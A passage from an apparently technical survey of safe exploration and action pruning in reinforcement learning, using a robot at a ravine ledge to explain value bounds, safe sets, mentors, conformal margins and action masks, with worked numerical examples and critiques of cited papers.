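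| Smoothness | Danger changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | A safe place to start and readings along the way |
| Analogy | A harmless action behaves almost like the dangerous one | A low ledge to practise on and a limit on the difference |
| A mentor | Someone can choose well where the robot cannot | A person who knows whether this ledge holds |
| Never trying | Nothing about the ledge | Nothing, but the robot may lose 10 on every trip |

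### Why the widest bounds remove nothing

The pruning test has the same problem. If both worlds are possible, the bounds on the ledge are valid only if U is at least 20 and L is at most −100. The values 20 and −100 are also the best and worst returns the robot can get.

With U at 20, the robot can prune the ledge only if another route guarantees a return above 20, which no route can do. With L at −100, the robot cannot use the ledge to prune any other route, since no upper bound lies below the worst possible return. If the robot has tried nothing, every action has these bounds, so it can prune none of them. Slightly tighter bounds hardly help. Lowering the ledge's upper bound to 19 would matter only if some other route guaranteed more than 19.

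In long tasks, knowing an action's immediate reward is rarely enough to rule it out. In an MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100. If the designer knows that an untried action gives no immediate reward, but not where it leads, its value could still be as high as 0.99 × 100 = 99. The test therefore removes it only if another action guarantees more than 99% of the largest possible return.

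More computation cannot narrow these bounds, because both worlds are consistent with all the robot's information. The designer needs a fact or an assumption that excludes at least one of them.

### Extending a known safe region

One such assumption is that nearby places are about equally dangerous. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give every state s a safety value g(s), which the agent does not know in advance. A state is safe if g(s) is at least some threshold h. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe, and it knows a constant K such that the safety values of two states differ by at most K times the distance between them. (Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant.)

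If l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety value of a certified state s′, then a state s at distance d is safe whenever

l(s′) − Kd ≥ h

The agent can certify s this way without visiting it. It must also be able to reach s from the certified region and get back through certified states. It then moves to the edge of the region, takes more readings and extends the region again.

Suppose the robot needs a ledge at least 40 cm wide, and a geologist guarantees that the width changes by at most 5 cm per metre. If the robot's readings show that the ledge is at least 65 cm wide where it stands, the next 5 metres are safe. If they show only 45 cm, it can advance 1 metre before it has to measure again. In this way it could cross a solid ledge, confirming that each step is safe before taking it. But if a piece of rock has broken away, the geologist's guarantee is false and the robot may walk into the gap.

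When some actions cannot be tried even once, the agent must prove a state safe before entering it, whereas the pruning test leaves an action available until someone proves it inferior.

The agent estimates g by averaging noisy readings taken within a chosen distance λ. The margin of error is infinite where there are no readings nearby. Elsewhere it is Kλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays in safe states throughout the run. After a finite exploration phase, its policy is also within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best policy restricted to the safe space, where b is the margin at which exploration stops.

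This second guarantee is weak in practice because b must exceed Kλ however much data the agent collects. In the experiments, K was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the permitted loss is more than 16. This is equivalent to losing more than 0.16 at every step, compared with the learned policy's mean reward of 0.981 in the larger experiment.

That experiment simulated a rover on real Martian terrain data, using a 40-by-40 grid in which slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. The new method had no safety violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model that requires more computation, had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. However, the new method needs more exploration steps, which matters if steps take longer than calculations, as they would for a real rover.

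The evidence on safety is weak. The published table gives one result per method with no spread across runs, so one violation against none could easily be chance. It also lists 1,979 certified safe states for the new method and 674 for the earlier one, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the count must include something other than distinct cells. The guarantee depends on the terrain satisfying the limit K, and a run without accidents does not establish that it did.

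The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action will take it, which is not true of a robot that might slip off the ledge.

### Practising on a similar action

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, allow actions to have random results. They compare their method, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, to a tightrope walker who practises on a wire close to the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer gives the agent a list of analogies between state-action pairs. Each analogy matches the possible results of one pair with those of another and limits the total difference in their probabilities to a known number Δ. If two analogous actions can each end only with the robot crossing a ledge or falling from it, their probabilities of a fall differ by at most Δ/2.

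The designer must also know a number τ such that every possible result of an action has a probability of at least τ. Otherwise, no number of trials without a fall could show that a fall is impossible, since falls might be very rare.

Suppose there is a similar ledge half a metre above soft sand, with τ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.0025. If the robot could fall from this low ledge, each crossing would have at least a 1% chance of a fall, and the chance of 299 crossings without one would be below 5%. After 299 crossings without a fall, the robot can conclude with 95% confidence that it cannot fall from the low ledge. Its chance of falling from the high ledge is then at most 0.00125. This is less than τ, so it must be zero, and the robot can cross the high ledge.

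In the collapsing world, the low ledge also gives way and drops the robot onto the sand. Because of the analogy, the robot can tell the two worlds apart before it takes any real risk.

An analogy can be much rougher if it is used to rule an action out than if it is used to clear it. If the robot has established that it falls from the low ledge 30% of the time, any Δ below 0.43 is enough to rule out the high one, which is over 170 times the difference allowed for clearing it. The robot needs as many trials as in the previous section, but the falls are now harmless.

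Roderick and colleagues use analogies only to show that actions are safe, and they need strong assumptions to do so. The rewards are known in advance, and negative rewards mark immediate danger, so the agent only has to learn which actions lead to danger later. The agent starts with a set of safe actions among which it can move freely. Whenever it is about to extend this set, there must be a route back on which every new action resembles one already in the set, with Δ no larger than τ/4. Otherwise the agent could stay in a small region and act suboptimally forever.

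Under these assumptions, the agent has a provable probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs. There is also a proven limit on the number of steps on which its policy is noticeably worse than the best safe policy, and that limit grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

The best safe policy may be much worse than the best policy, because it uses only actions from which the agent can return to its starting set with certainty and without danger. Crossing a ledge with p = 0.05 is worth 14, more than walking round, but the method would never allow it. The method would also keep the robot off a harmless plateau if there were no way back.

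The method never reached a dangerous state in tests on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares and on a simple platform game, with five trials per agent. On the grid, ordinary ε-greedy exploration reached 915 dangerous states on average and R-max reached 5,016, even though both could use the analogies to learn faster. A method that explores only where it expects high rewards reached 85. These problems are small and the analogies were built in, whereas finding trustworthy analogies is likely to be the main difficulty in a real task.

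### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the ledge can also tell the robot which world it is in. She might cross if the ledge is solid and walk around if it would collapse, so the robot can learn without risk by asking what she would do. This works only if her choices differ between the worlds. If she always walks around out of caution, the robot learns nothing from her answer.

An agent that asks a mentor for help at every step is safe but never becomes independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much less it can ask. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival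 minus its own.

Another assumption, called "local generalization", is that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using the mentor's answer from a situation at distance d adds at most Kd to the risk, for some constant K that the agent need not know.

Even so, a mentor is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero, the agent's regret tends to 1 in the worst case, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

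For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and K = 1. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent guesses in at least 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to some class of reasonably simple policies. Here, simple means that the class has finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of a class's complexity. The VC version also requires that situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The agent then learns to predict the mentor's choice and usually follows its prediction. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose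 the predicted action. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

With this method, the regret over the whole run and the share of rounds with a question both shrink to zero as the planned run gets longer. The 2025 paper improves the limit on questions by generalizing the method. If n numbers describe each situation and the run has T steps, the limit on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), compared with T^(−1/(4n+2)), up to a logarithm, in the 2024 version. Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these figures:

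| Numbers describing a situation, n | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million (2024) | The same (2025) | Steps needed for a share of 1% (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might ask for help far less often. But a robot with a camera receives thousands of numbers at every step, so the theory guarantees its independence only if it can compress them into a few that still indicate the danger. The bound on regret shrinks just as slowly.

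Plaut and colleagues also extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions. The average gap in reward between agent and mentor shrinks to zero, and the agent again asks questions on a shrinking share of steps. Agent and mentor start in the same state but follow their own paths, so if the agent falls into the ravine, its later losses count towards its regret. But the guarantee depends on the mentor's quality. If the mentor always walks round, the agent can do the same forever and have no regret, even if the ledge would earn twice the reward.

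### Pessimism about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent assigns probabilities to a large set of models of the world and updates them as it learns. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. It tends to ask the mentor to act when the mentor's policy might earn much more than that worst-case return, and it always asks if the worst case for every policy is zero, the lowest possible value.

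The proof uses the two-worlds argument to protect the agent. For any event that has never happened, the agent's set of models contains one that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward from then on. The two models have agreed so far, so the agent's experience cannot distinguish them. If the second model's share of the agent's belief is large enough, it stays among the models that the agent considers. Any policy that causes the event at once then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

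Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. Nobody has to describe the event or recognize it as dangerous, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − share of belief) / (initial probability of the twin)

If the twin's initial probability is one in 100,000, keeping the failure probability below 5% requires a share of at least 99.99995%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the probabilities of both the true model and the twin, so a lower share is enough.

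In the long run, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to prefer the better action, because both have precedents. Likewise, if the mentor sometimes crosses the ledge, the robot can learn to cross more often than she does.

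An action with a precedent can still be dangerous. In the theorem, an event is what the agent chooses to do, such as stepping onto the ledge, and not the chance result of that choice. Once the mentor has crossed safely, stepping onto the ledge is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem does not rule out the robot doing it, even if p is 0.3. The results also give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before it becomes independent, and the calculations are in general intractable.

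A mentor who watches the robot and stops it when necessary may not prevent every dangerous sequence of actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence that she would never have carried out herself. An agent that relies on her actions instead of her vetoes is protected from such sequences.

### Leaving the action untried

Without a similar action or a mentor, the robot can stay off the ledge, losing up to 10 per trip, but it will never find out whether the ledge would hold.

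*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate must keep trying every action, however badly earlier attempts went. For any action and any number n, one such environment matches the real one until the agent has tried the action n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. To approach optimal behaviour there too, the agent has to make the n-th attempt, and this is true for every n.

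If each attempt at a dangerous action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it. The paper proves that such an agent ends up either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. For a capable agent, no longer being able to destroy itself would mean losing much of its power to act. The proof assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent already receiving such reward could stop exploring.

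Agents that maximize expected return according to their beliefs can stop exploring, as an example in the paper shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 at every step from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because there is a 25% chance that it gives 1 immediately. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it gives 1 on the next attempt is below 1%, so the agent never tries it again and, in some worlds, misses the chance to double its reward.

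Whether one attempt is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the robot would survive a failure. Suppose the ledge is either solid or certain to collapse, and the robot has 100 trips to make, with no discounting between trips. If the ledge is solid, crossing it on every trip gains 10 × 100 = 1,000 over walking. If it collapses and someone can recover the robot, the attempt returns 110 less than walking. Trying the ledge once then raises the expected return if the probability that it is solid is above 9.9%. If the fall destroys the robot, it also loses 10 on each of the other 99 trips, and the threshold rises to 52.4%.

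With 1,000 trips, the thresholds are 1.1% and 50.2%. More trips make a recoverable risk much more attractive but hardly change the case for an irreversible one. An agent trained with regular resets may therefore learn to take risks that are unacceptable once the resets stop.

Staying off the ledge is the designer's decision, not a result of the pruning test, and it may exclude the optimal policy. It helps to record such decisions separately from pruning results. If the engineer later proves that p is below 1/12, she should allow the robot to use a ledge that it avoided only for lack of information. If the bounds had already proved the ledge suboptimal, her new result would mean that one of the two proofs was wrong.

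## Pruning with approximate values

Designers often have an estimate of every action's value but no proven bounds. An engineer might solve a simplified model of the ravine, for example, or train a neural network in a simulator. She can turn her estimates into bounds and apply the pruning test as before only if she knows their largest error over all states and actions. She rarely knows this for a neural network.

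### Keeping every action within 2β of the best

Write Q̂(s,a) for the designer's estimate of Q*(s,a), and suppose that the two never differ by more than β, whatever the state and action. Abel and colleagues keep action a in state s if

Q̂(s,a) ≥ max_b Q̂(s,b) − 2β

and prune it otherwise. They prove that this rule never removes an optimal action and that no surviving action has a gap above 4β.

Both results follow from the interval test. The estimate gives a lower bound of Q̂(s,a) − β and an upper bound of Q̂(s,a) + β, so the test removes a if

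Q̂(s,a) + β < max_b Q̂(s,b) − β

Moving β to the right-hand side gives the rule above. The bounds are valid, so every optimal action survives. Each interval is 2β wide, and a surviving action's gap is at most the combined width of its own interval and an optimal action's interval, or 4β.

The gap can reach 4β. Let β be 1, and suppose two actions are worth 10 and 6. If the estimates are 9 and 7, each is off by exactly 1. They differ by 2, which is 2β, so the rule keeps the worse action even though its gap is 4. This requires errors of the full size in opposite directions, so surviving actions will usually have smaller gaps. The designer can also calculate a tighter limit for each action by adding 2β to the amount by which its estimate trails the highest one. The action with the highest estimate therefore has a gap of at most 2β.

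### From one action to a whole policy

Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the agent's policy is always worth at least V*(s) − 4β. Their proof covers only a single action, so it does not support this claim. An agent that is still learning can lose up to 4β at every step, or 4β/(1 − γ) in total.

The problem appears even in an MDP with one state, to which the agent always returns, and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.6. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1.

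| | Action with reward 1 | Action with reward 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True value Q* | 10 | 9.6 |
| Estimate Q̂ | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Return if the agent always takes it | 10 | 6 |

Both estimates are within 0.1 of the true values and differ by 0.2, so both actions survive. According to the stronger claim, every policy that uses them is worth at least 9.6. But an agent that always takes the worse action gets 6, a loss of 4, which is exactly 4β/(1 − γ). The example does not depend on the gap between the estimates being exactly at the pruning threshold. If the lower reward is 0.61, the worse action can survive with a gap below the threshold, and always taking it yields 6.1.

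The correct guarantee is therefore

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − 4β/(1 − γ)

for every policy π that uses only surviving actions. This is much more demanding in long tasks. If γ is 0.99 and the designer will tolerate a total loss of 1, β must be at most 0.0025, even though values can be as high as 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, Si and Wei (2026) divide the loss at each step into two parts. The filtering loss is the difference in value between the optimal action and the best action left after pruning. The selection loss comes from choosing a worse action than the best one left.

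If β is correct, the filtering loss is zero, and all of the loss comes from the agent's choices. In the example, the selection loss is 0.4 at every step. An agent that takes the worse action on 5% of steps loses 0.05 × 0.4/0.1 = 0.2 in total. The stronger claim is therefore most likely to fail early in learning, when the agent still chooses badly. The agent can improve later because the optimal actions remain available.

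### Choosing the margin

On a ledge with p = 0.3, crossing is worth −16 and walking round is worth 10, a difference of 26. If each estimate can be off by up to β, the estimated difference lies between 26 − 2β and 26 + 2β. The rule prunes crossing if the estimated difference is larger than the margin of 2β.

| β | Margin 2β | Estimated lead of walking | The ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 22 to 30 | Always pruned |
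| 5 | 10 | 16 to 36 | Always pruned |
| 6.5 | 13 | 13 to 39 | Can survive |
| 10 | 20 | 6 to 46 | Can survive |
| 20 | 40 | −14 to 66 | Can survive and even look better than walking |

The rule is certain to prune the ledge only if β is below 6.5, a quarter of the gap. An error of 6.5 in the ledge's value corresponds to an error of about 0.054 in p. A worse fall hardly relaxes the limit on the error in p. If a fall returns −1,000, the gap is 296 and β can be almost 74, but any error in p also has a larger effect on the value, so the permitted error in p rises only to about 0.073.

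The designer can choose a margin m other than 2β. Optimal actions always survive if m is at least 2β, and an action with gap g is certain to be pruned if m is below g − 2β. Both conditions can hold only if g is greater than 4β. If she knows that every catastrophic action has a gap of at least g, the safest choice is m = g/2, which works for any β below g/4. If g is 26, the margin is 13, and she only has to establish that β is below 6.5.

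A margin that is too narrow can do more harm than no pruning. Suppose the designer estimates that walking is worth 2 and the ledge 6, and assumes that β is 1. The ledge leads by 4, which exceeds the margin of 2, so the rule removes walking. But the estimates are actually off by 8 and 22. The robot has to cross the ledge on every trip and falls on 30% of them. Without pruning, a robot with the same estimates would also prefer the ledge at first, but random exploration would eventually lead it to try walking and learn that it is better.

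The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the action with the highest estimate is never pruned. The robot's returns would reveal it, since an average that settles near −16 is not within 1 of an estimate of 6, but by then the robot has probably fallen several times.

The true error must exceed the assumed β by more than g/2 for the rule to remove the best action and leave only one with a gap of g. In the ledge example, the true error would have to be above 14. A designer can also guard against this mistake by exempting from pruning a route she knows is safe. Keeping this extra action cannot cause the rule to remove an optimal one, and it gives the robot an alternative to the ledge at all times.

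Using one β for all actions also wastes information. The robot has the exact value of walking round, so only the estimate for the ledge can be wrong. With a separate error for each action, the test is certain to remove the ledge if the error in the ledge's value is below 13, twice the previous limit.

Errors that all actions share don't matter either. If every estimate in a state is 50 too high, the differences between them are still correct. The designer can therefore replace the margin of 2β with d, the largest error in the difference between any two estimates in the same state. Optimal actions still survive, and surviving actions have gaps of at most 2d.

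*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) compares actions in a similar way in models with unknown parameters. Suppose the chance of a fall is between 0 and 0.3 on one ledge and always 0.1 higher on a second. The first ledge is worth between −16 and 20, and the second between −28 and 8. These intervals overlap, so the ordinary test removes neither action, but the second ledge is worse by 12 whatever the unknown probability is. The paper uses an automatic solver to compare two actions under the same parameter values, and gives an example where this removes an action that a comparison with the state's worst-case value cannot.

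### Average error and largest error

Training a neural network lowers its average error on the training data, but the 2β rule depends on the largest error across all state-action pairs. Suppose a network is off by 50 for one in 10,000 pairs and by 0.01 for the rest. Its average error is about 0.015, but β is 50.

Q* is usually unknown during training, so the error cannot be measured directly. Many methods instead reduce the Bellman residual, the difference between an estimate and its own Bellman update. If the residual is at most e everywhere, β is at most e/(1 − γ), because the estimate is within e of its update and the update is within γβ of Q*, which gives β ≤ e + γβ. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 allows β to be as large as 1.

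If the designer knows only the average residual, she must also assume a limit, C, on how many times more often the policy encounters any state than the training data does. Under this assumption, *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026) shows that the error in a fixed policy's values is at most √C/(1 − γ) times the residual, with both measured as root-mean-square averages. With C = 100 and γ = 0.99, an average residual of 0.01 means the average error could be as large as 10. No finite C exists if the policy reaches states that the data does not cover. Even when the bound applies, it limits only the average error, so the error at the ledge could be much larger.

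Exploring agents reach new states, and pruning also changes where an agent goes. Si and Wei point out that a threshold suited to one policy may not suit another. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) gives an error bound with three parts. More computation reduces one, and more samples reduce another. The third depends on how often the policy leaves the region the method controls, and it is generally the largest. Abel and colleagues raise a similar concern about training a classifier to recognize catastrophic actions. The classifier has to identify every such action, while the situations the agent encounters keep changing.

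Enough data would solve the problem in principle, but the amount needed can be enormous. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) study how many samples a training method needs to guarantee a given accuracy on every input. They prove that, under very general conditions, this number grows exponentially with the network's depth and the number of input variables. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) finds that guaranteeing an error of at most ε with d input variables takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, this is ten billion samples, ignoring constants.

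These results apply to the hardest functions in a large class, when the only assumption is that neural networks can represent or approximate the function well. A designer who assumes more, for example that the value depends on only two of the inputs, might need far less data but would have to justify that assumption.

### What a clean sample establishes

A designer can test an assumed error limit β on random state-action pairs. Suppose she draws n pairs, works out their true values and finds that every estimate is within β of the true value. If the error exceeded β for a share q of all pairs, the chance of finding no such error in n draws would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a q of about 3/n. After 1,000 draws with no error above β, she can therefore be 95% confident that the error exceeds β for less than about 0.3% of pairs.

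From this she learns how often the estimate might be wrong, but not by how much. At a rate of 0.3%, the error would exceed β 1,200 times in a run of 400,000 actions. She would need about 1.2 million clean cases to bring the expected number below one.

The result also holds only for the distribution she sampled. If the robot visits the ledge 100 times as often as her sample did, an error rate of 0.3% in the test could become 30% in use. She also has to fix β and the network before she draws the cases. If the test fails and she retrains the network on the cases that failed, finding no errors on the same sample proves very little.

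The true values are also hard to find. Running a good policy in a simulator gives a lower bound on Q*, which can show that an estimate is too low but not that it is too high. To detect that a network overestimates the ledge's value, she needs an upper bound, for example from an easier version of the problem.

### Learned elimination in text games

*Learn What Not to Learn* describes an early method for pruning with neural networks, which eliminated actions that a game was likely to reject instead of using value bounds. The agent played Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". The game rejects commands that make no sense, such as taking an object that isn't there. One network estimated the values of commands, and a second learned to predict rejections. The agent eliminated a command if even a cautious estimate of its rejection rate was above 0.6.

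This method needs no β. A rejection arrives immediately, so it is easier to predict than a return that depends on hundreds of later moves. The guarantee on the predictions assumes that the expected signal is linear in the features the second network has learned. But these features change during training, so the program has to refit the linear function at regular intervals. The experiments also used a constant for the width of the confidence intervals, although in theory it should grow with the data. The proof therefore supports the design but doesn't strictly apply to the agent that played the game.

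| Agent | Number of commands | Score out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | About 150 | 13.5 |
| With elimination, 1 million steps | 131 | 39 |
| With elimination, 2 million steps | 131 | 44 |
| Another earlier agent | About 500 | 8.8 |
| With elimination, 1 or 2 million steps | 1,227 | 16 |

The scores with elimination are averages of the best result in each of five runs. In a smaller quest with 215 commands, the agent did about as well as an agent whose designers had cut the list to 35 commands.

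Other changes to the learner soon produced equally good scores on this game. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reports that, without elimination, its agent scored 40 after one million steps. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) reached a comparable score with a different method in about half the training steps, though none of its agents got past a difficult quest at 35 points.

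Zork is also a poor test of safe exploration, because a rejected command only wastes a turn. "Learn What Not to Learn", which introduced the elimination agent, leaves pruning by low estimated values to future work.

### Ensembles, conformal margins and proofs

More recently, researchers have tried to measure how far a network's estimates might be wrong. A common approach is to train an ensemble of several networks and check how much their estimates differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Ensemble methods use the difference as a penalty, so that the agent does not rely on estimates with little evidence behind them.

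But disagreement between networks does not bound their error. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of disagreement varies from task to task, and *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026), which deals with a different kind of prediction, notes that disagreement does not give calibrated intervals by itself. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If five networks put the value of the ledge between 5.8 and 6.2 and the true value is −16, an error estimate based on their disagreement would be about 0.2, but the actual error is about 22.

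Both papers therefore use conformal prediction, which sets the margin from errors on cases kept out of training. With 99 such cases, for example, the designer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. The error on a new case will be within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, if the new case comes from the same source as the others. The method places no limit on the size of the errors in the remaining 5%.

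*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that separates safe states from unsafe ones. It tightens the requirement for calling a state safe so that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a chosen share of the accepted states are unsafe. This guarantee limits overall risk, but pruning with β requires a bound that holds in every state.

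Si and Wei use a related method for pruning itself, in a system that recommends videos and films. The system keeps every item whose estimated value trails the best by no more than a threshold. If it has kept none of the items in a target group of good ones, it raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and otherwise it lowers the threshold by ηα. Here α is the share of misses that the designer accepts and η is the step size. After T steps, the observed share of misses differs from α by at most

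(W + η)/(ηT)

where W is the range spanned by the initial threshold and the thresholds that would have been just high enough at each step. With α = 5%, η = 0.1, W = 10 and T = 10,000, the share of misses is at most about 6%. This holds even if the network and policy keep changing.

The guarantee does little for safety, though. It limits how often the system fails to keep a good action, but it doesn't ensure that the system removes dangerous actions, and the permitted misses could all occur in dangerous places, such as the edge of a ravine. The system also has to learn whether the actions it kept included a good one, and trying a single action generally doesn't reveal this. In the experiments, a simulator supplied this information, counting items as good if they were likely to get an immediate positive response. Si and Wei acknowledge that this is a biased substitute for long-term value.

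They tested two versions of the method in 19 simulated configurations. In each one, at least one version offered the widest range of items, with 1.11 to 5.21 times the variety of the strongest competitor. The experiments did not measure harm.

Si and Wei also prove that if an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, pruning based on the same estimates never changes its behaviour, because that action is never pruned. This kind of pruning therefore affects only the agent's exploratory choices. If the agent's network gives the ledge route the highest estimate, the pruning cannot stop the agent from taking it.

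For very small networks, one can prove a limit on the largest error. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to approximate a value function for a mass moving along a line. A solver then looked for any point in the region where the network violated the equations for the true function by more than a set amount. If the solver proves there is no such point, the network's error is within a known limit throughout the region. If it finds one, the program can retrain the network with extra data from nearby.

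| Limit on the error | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Proved | 1,367 seconds |
| 0.27 | Counterexample found | 22 seconds |
| 0.27, after retraining | Proved | 2,735 seconds |
| 0.243 | Proved | 5,537 seconds |
| 0.2187 | Counterexample found | 237 seconds |

The final limit of 0.243 is the kind of bound the 2β rule needs. If it applied to action values, the margin would be 0.486, and the rule would always remove actions with a gap above 0.972. But the proof took more than an hour and a half for a tiny network, and Solanki and colleagues note that the solver restricts network size in practice. The method also requires the system's governing equations. During training, the researchers reduced the largest error in each batch as well as the average, because a low average can hide regions with large errors.

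### Language-model agents

No published work appears to use value estimates with a proven β to keep a language-model agent away from dangerous actions. Researchers do prune such agents' options, but mainly to save computation or speed up learning.

*PAC-CF* (2026) uses mathematics close to the 2β rule. It studies searches in which a language model suggests possible next steps, an evaluator scores them and a program permanently discards some of them. If the evaluator's bias is at most L, the program can reliably discard a step whose true value is far enough below the best. The required difference includes 4L to allow for bias, which corresponds to 4β. Repeated scoring reduces random noise but not bias, so in some cases no amount of repetition makes discarding a step reliable. In one group of searches, the program discarded the best step in 64.4% of cases when it kept only the four highest-scoring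 steps, and in 39.1% when it kept six.

*Greedy Is Enough* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why rough pruning often works for agents with many possible actions. If only a few actions matter, the number of samples needed to find them grows only logarithmically with the total number of actions. But if the agent has tried a useful action too rarely, no method can distinguish it from a useless one.

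In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), a language model estimates action values by predicting the reward and next observation for each candidate action, repeating this for several steps, and then estimating the future reward. The agent takes the action with the highest total. A mistake in any of these predictions can affect the estimate, so a designer would need a bound on the combined error to prune with these values.

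A language model can also choose which actions another agent may try. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model masks actions that look irrelevant to the agent's current goal, without calculating value bounds. Because the model can be wrong, the agent still takes masked actions with a small probability. The agent can therefore recover from a bad mask, but it can also take a dangerous action that the model correctly masked.

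## Blocking pruned actions during learning

Once a designer has pruned an action, something has to stop the agent from executing it, because learning algorithms do not do this by default. For example, ε-greedy exploration chooses among all actions, including pruned ones. Here, a mask is any mechanism that blocks pruned actions, though many papers use the word only for removing actions from the learner's choices. The mask also affects what the agent learns, and a badly designed one can teach the agent to stand still forever.

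### Four kinds of mask

Suppose the robot at the ravine can cross the ledge, walk round or wait, and the designer has pruned crossing the ledge. One option is to reject that action whenever the learner chooses it and request another. This needs no access to the learner's code, but a learner that always chooses the same action will never produce a different one. If the learner chooses at random and picks the ledge 99% of the time, it takes 100 requests on average to get an acceptable action.

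The program can also substitute a safe action, either a fixed fallback such as waiting or a random choice among the unpruned actions. A fixed fallback is available immediately, which matters for a machine that cannot pause. It also takes little computation, because the program can make the substitution without looking at any other action if the upper bound of the proposed action is below the lower bound of the fallback.

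If the designer can change the learner's code, she can remove pruned actions from its choices. The program must then determine which actions to prune before the learner chooses, so it may have to check every action in every state.

Abel and colleagues use a method that treats the learner as a black box. When the agent chooses a pruned action, their Algorithm 3 blocks it and returns the same state with a low reward, and the agent chooses again. The agent cannot distinguish this from an ordinary self-loop, a transition from a state back to itself. The method assumes that the environment can stay in the same state while the agent chooses again, which is not true for a car travelling at speed.

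In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025), the program keeps drawing actions until it gets an allowed one. It also trains the learner on penalized self-loops so that the learner proposes fewer forbidden actions. According to the paper, if the penalty has too little weight, the program will still have to reject many proposals.

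The choice of mask also changes how often the agent takes each surviving action. Suppose the robot's current policy picks the ledge 50% of the time, walking 40% and waiting 10%:

| Mask | Walks round | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again, with no learning in between | 80% | 20% |
| Remove the ledge from the choices | 80% | 20% |
| Substitute a random surviving action | 65% | 35% |
| Always substitute waiting | 40% | 60% |

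Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these shifts can cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume the training data come from the learner's current policy.

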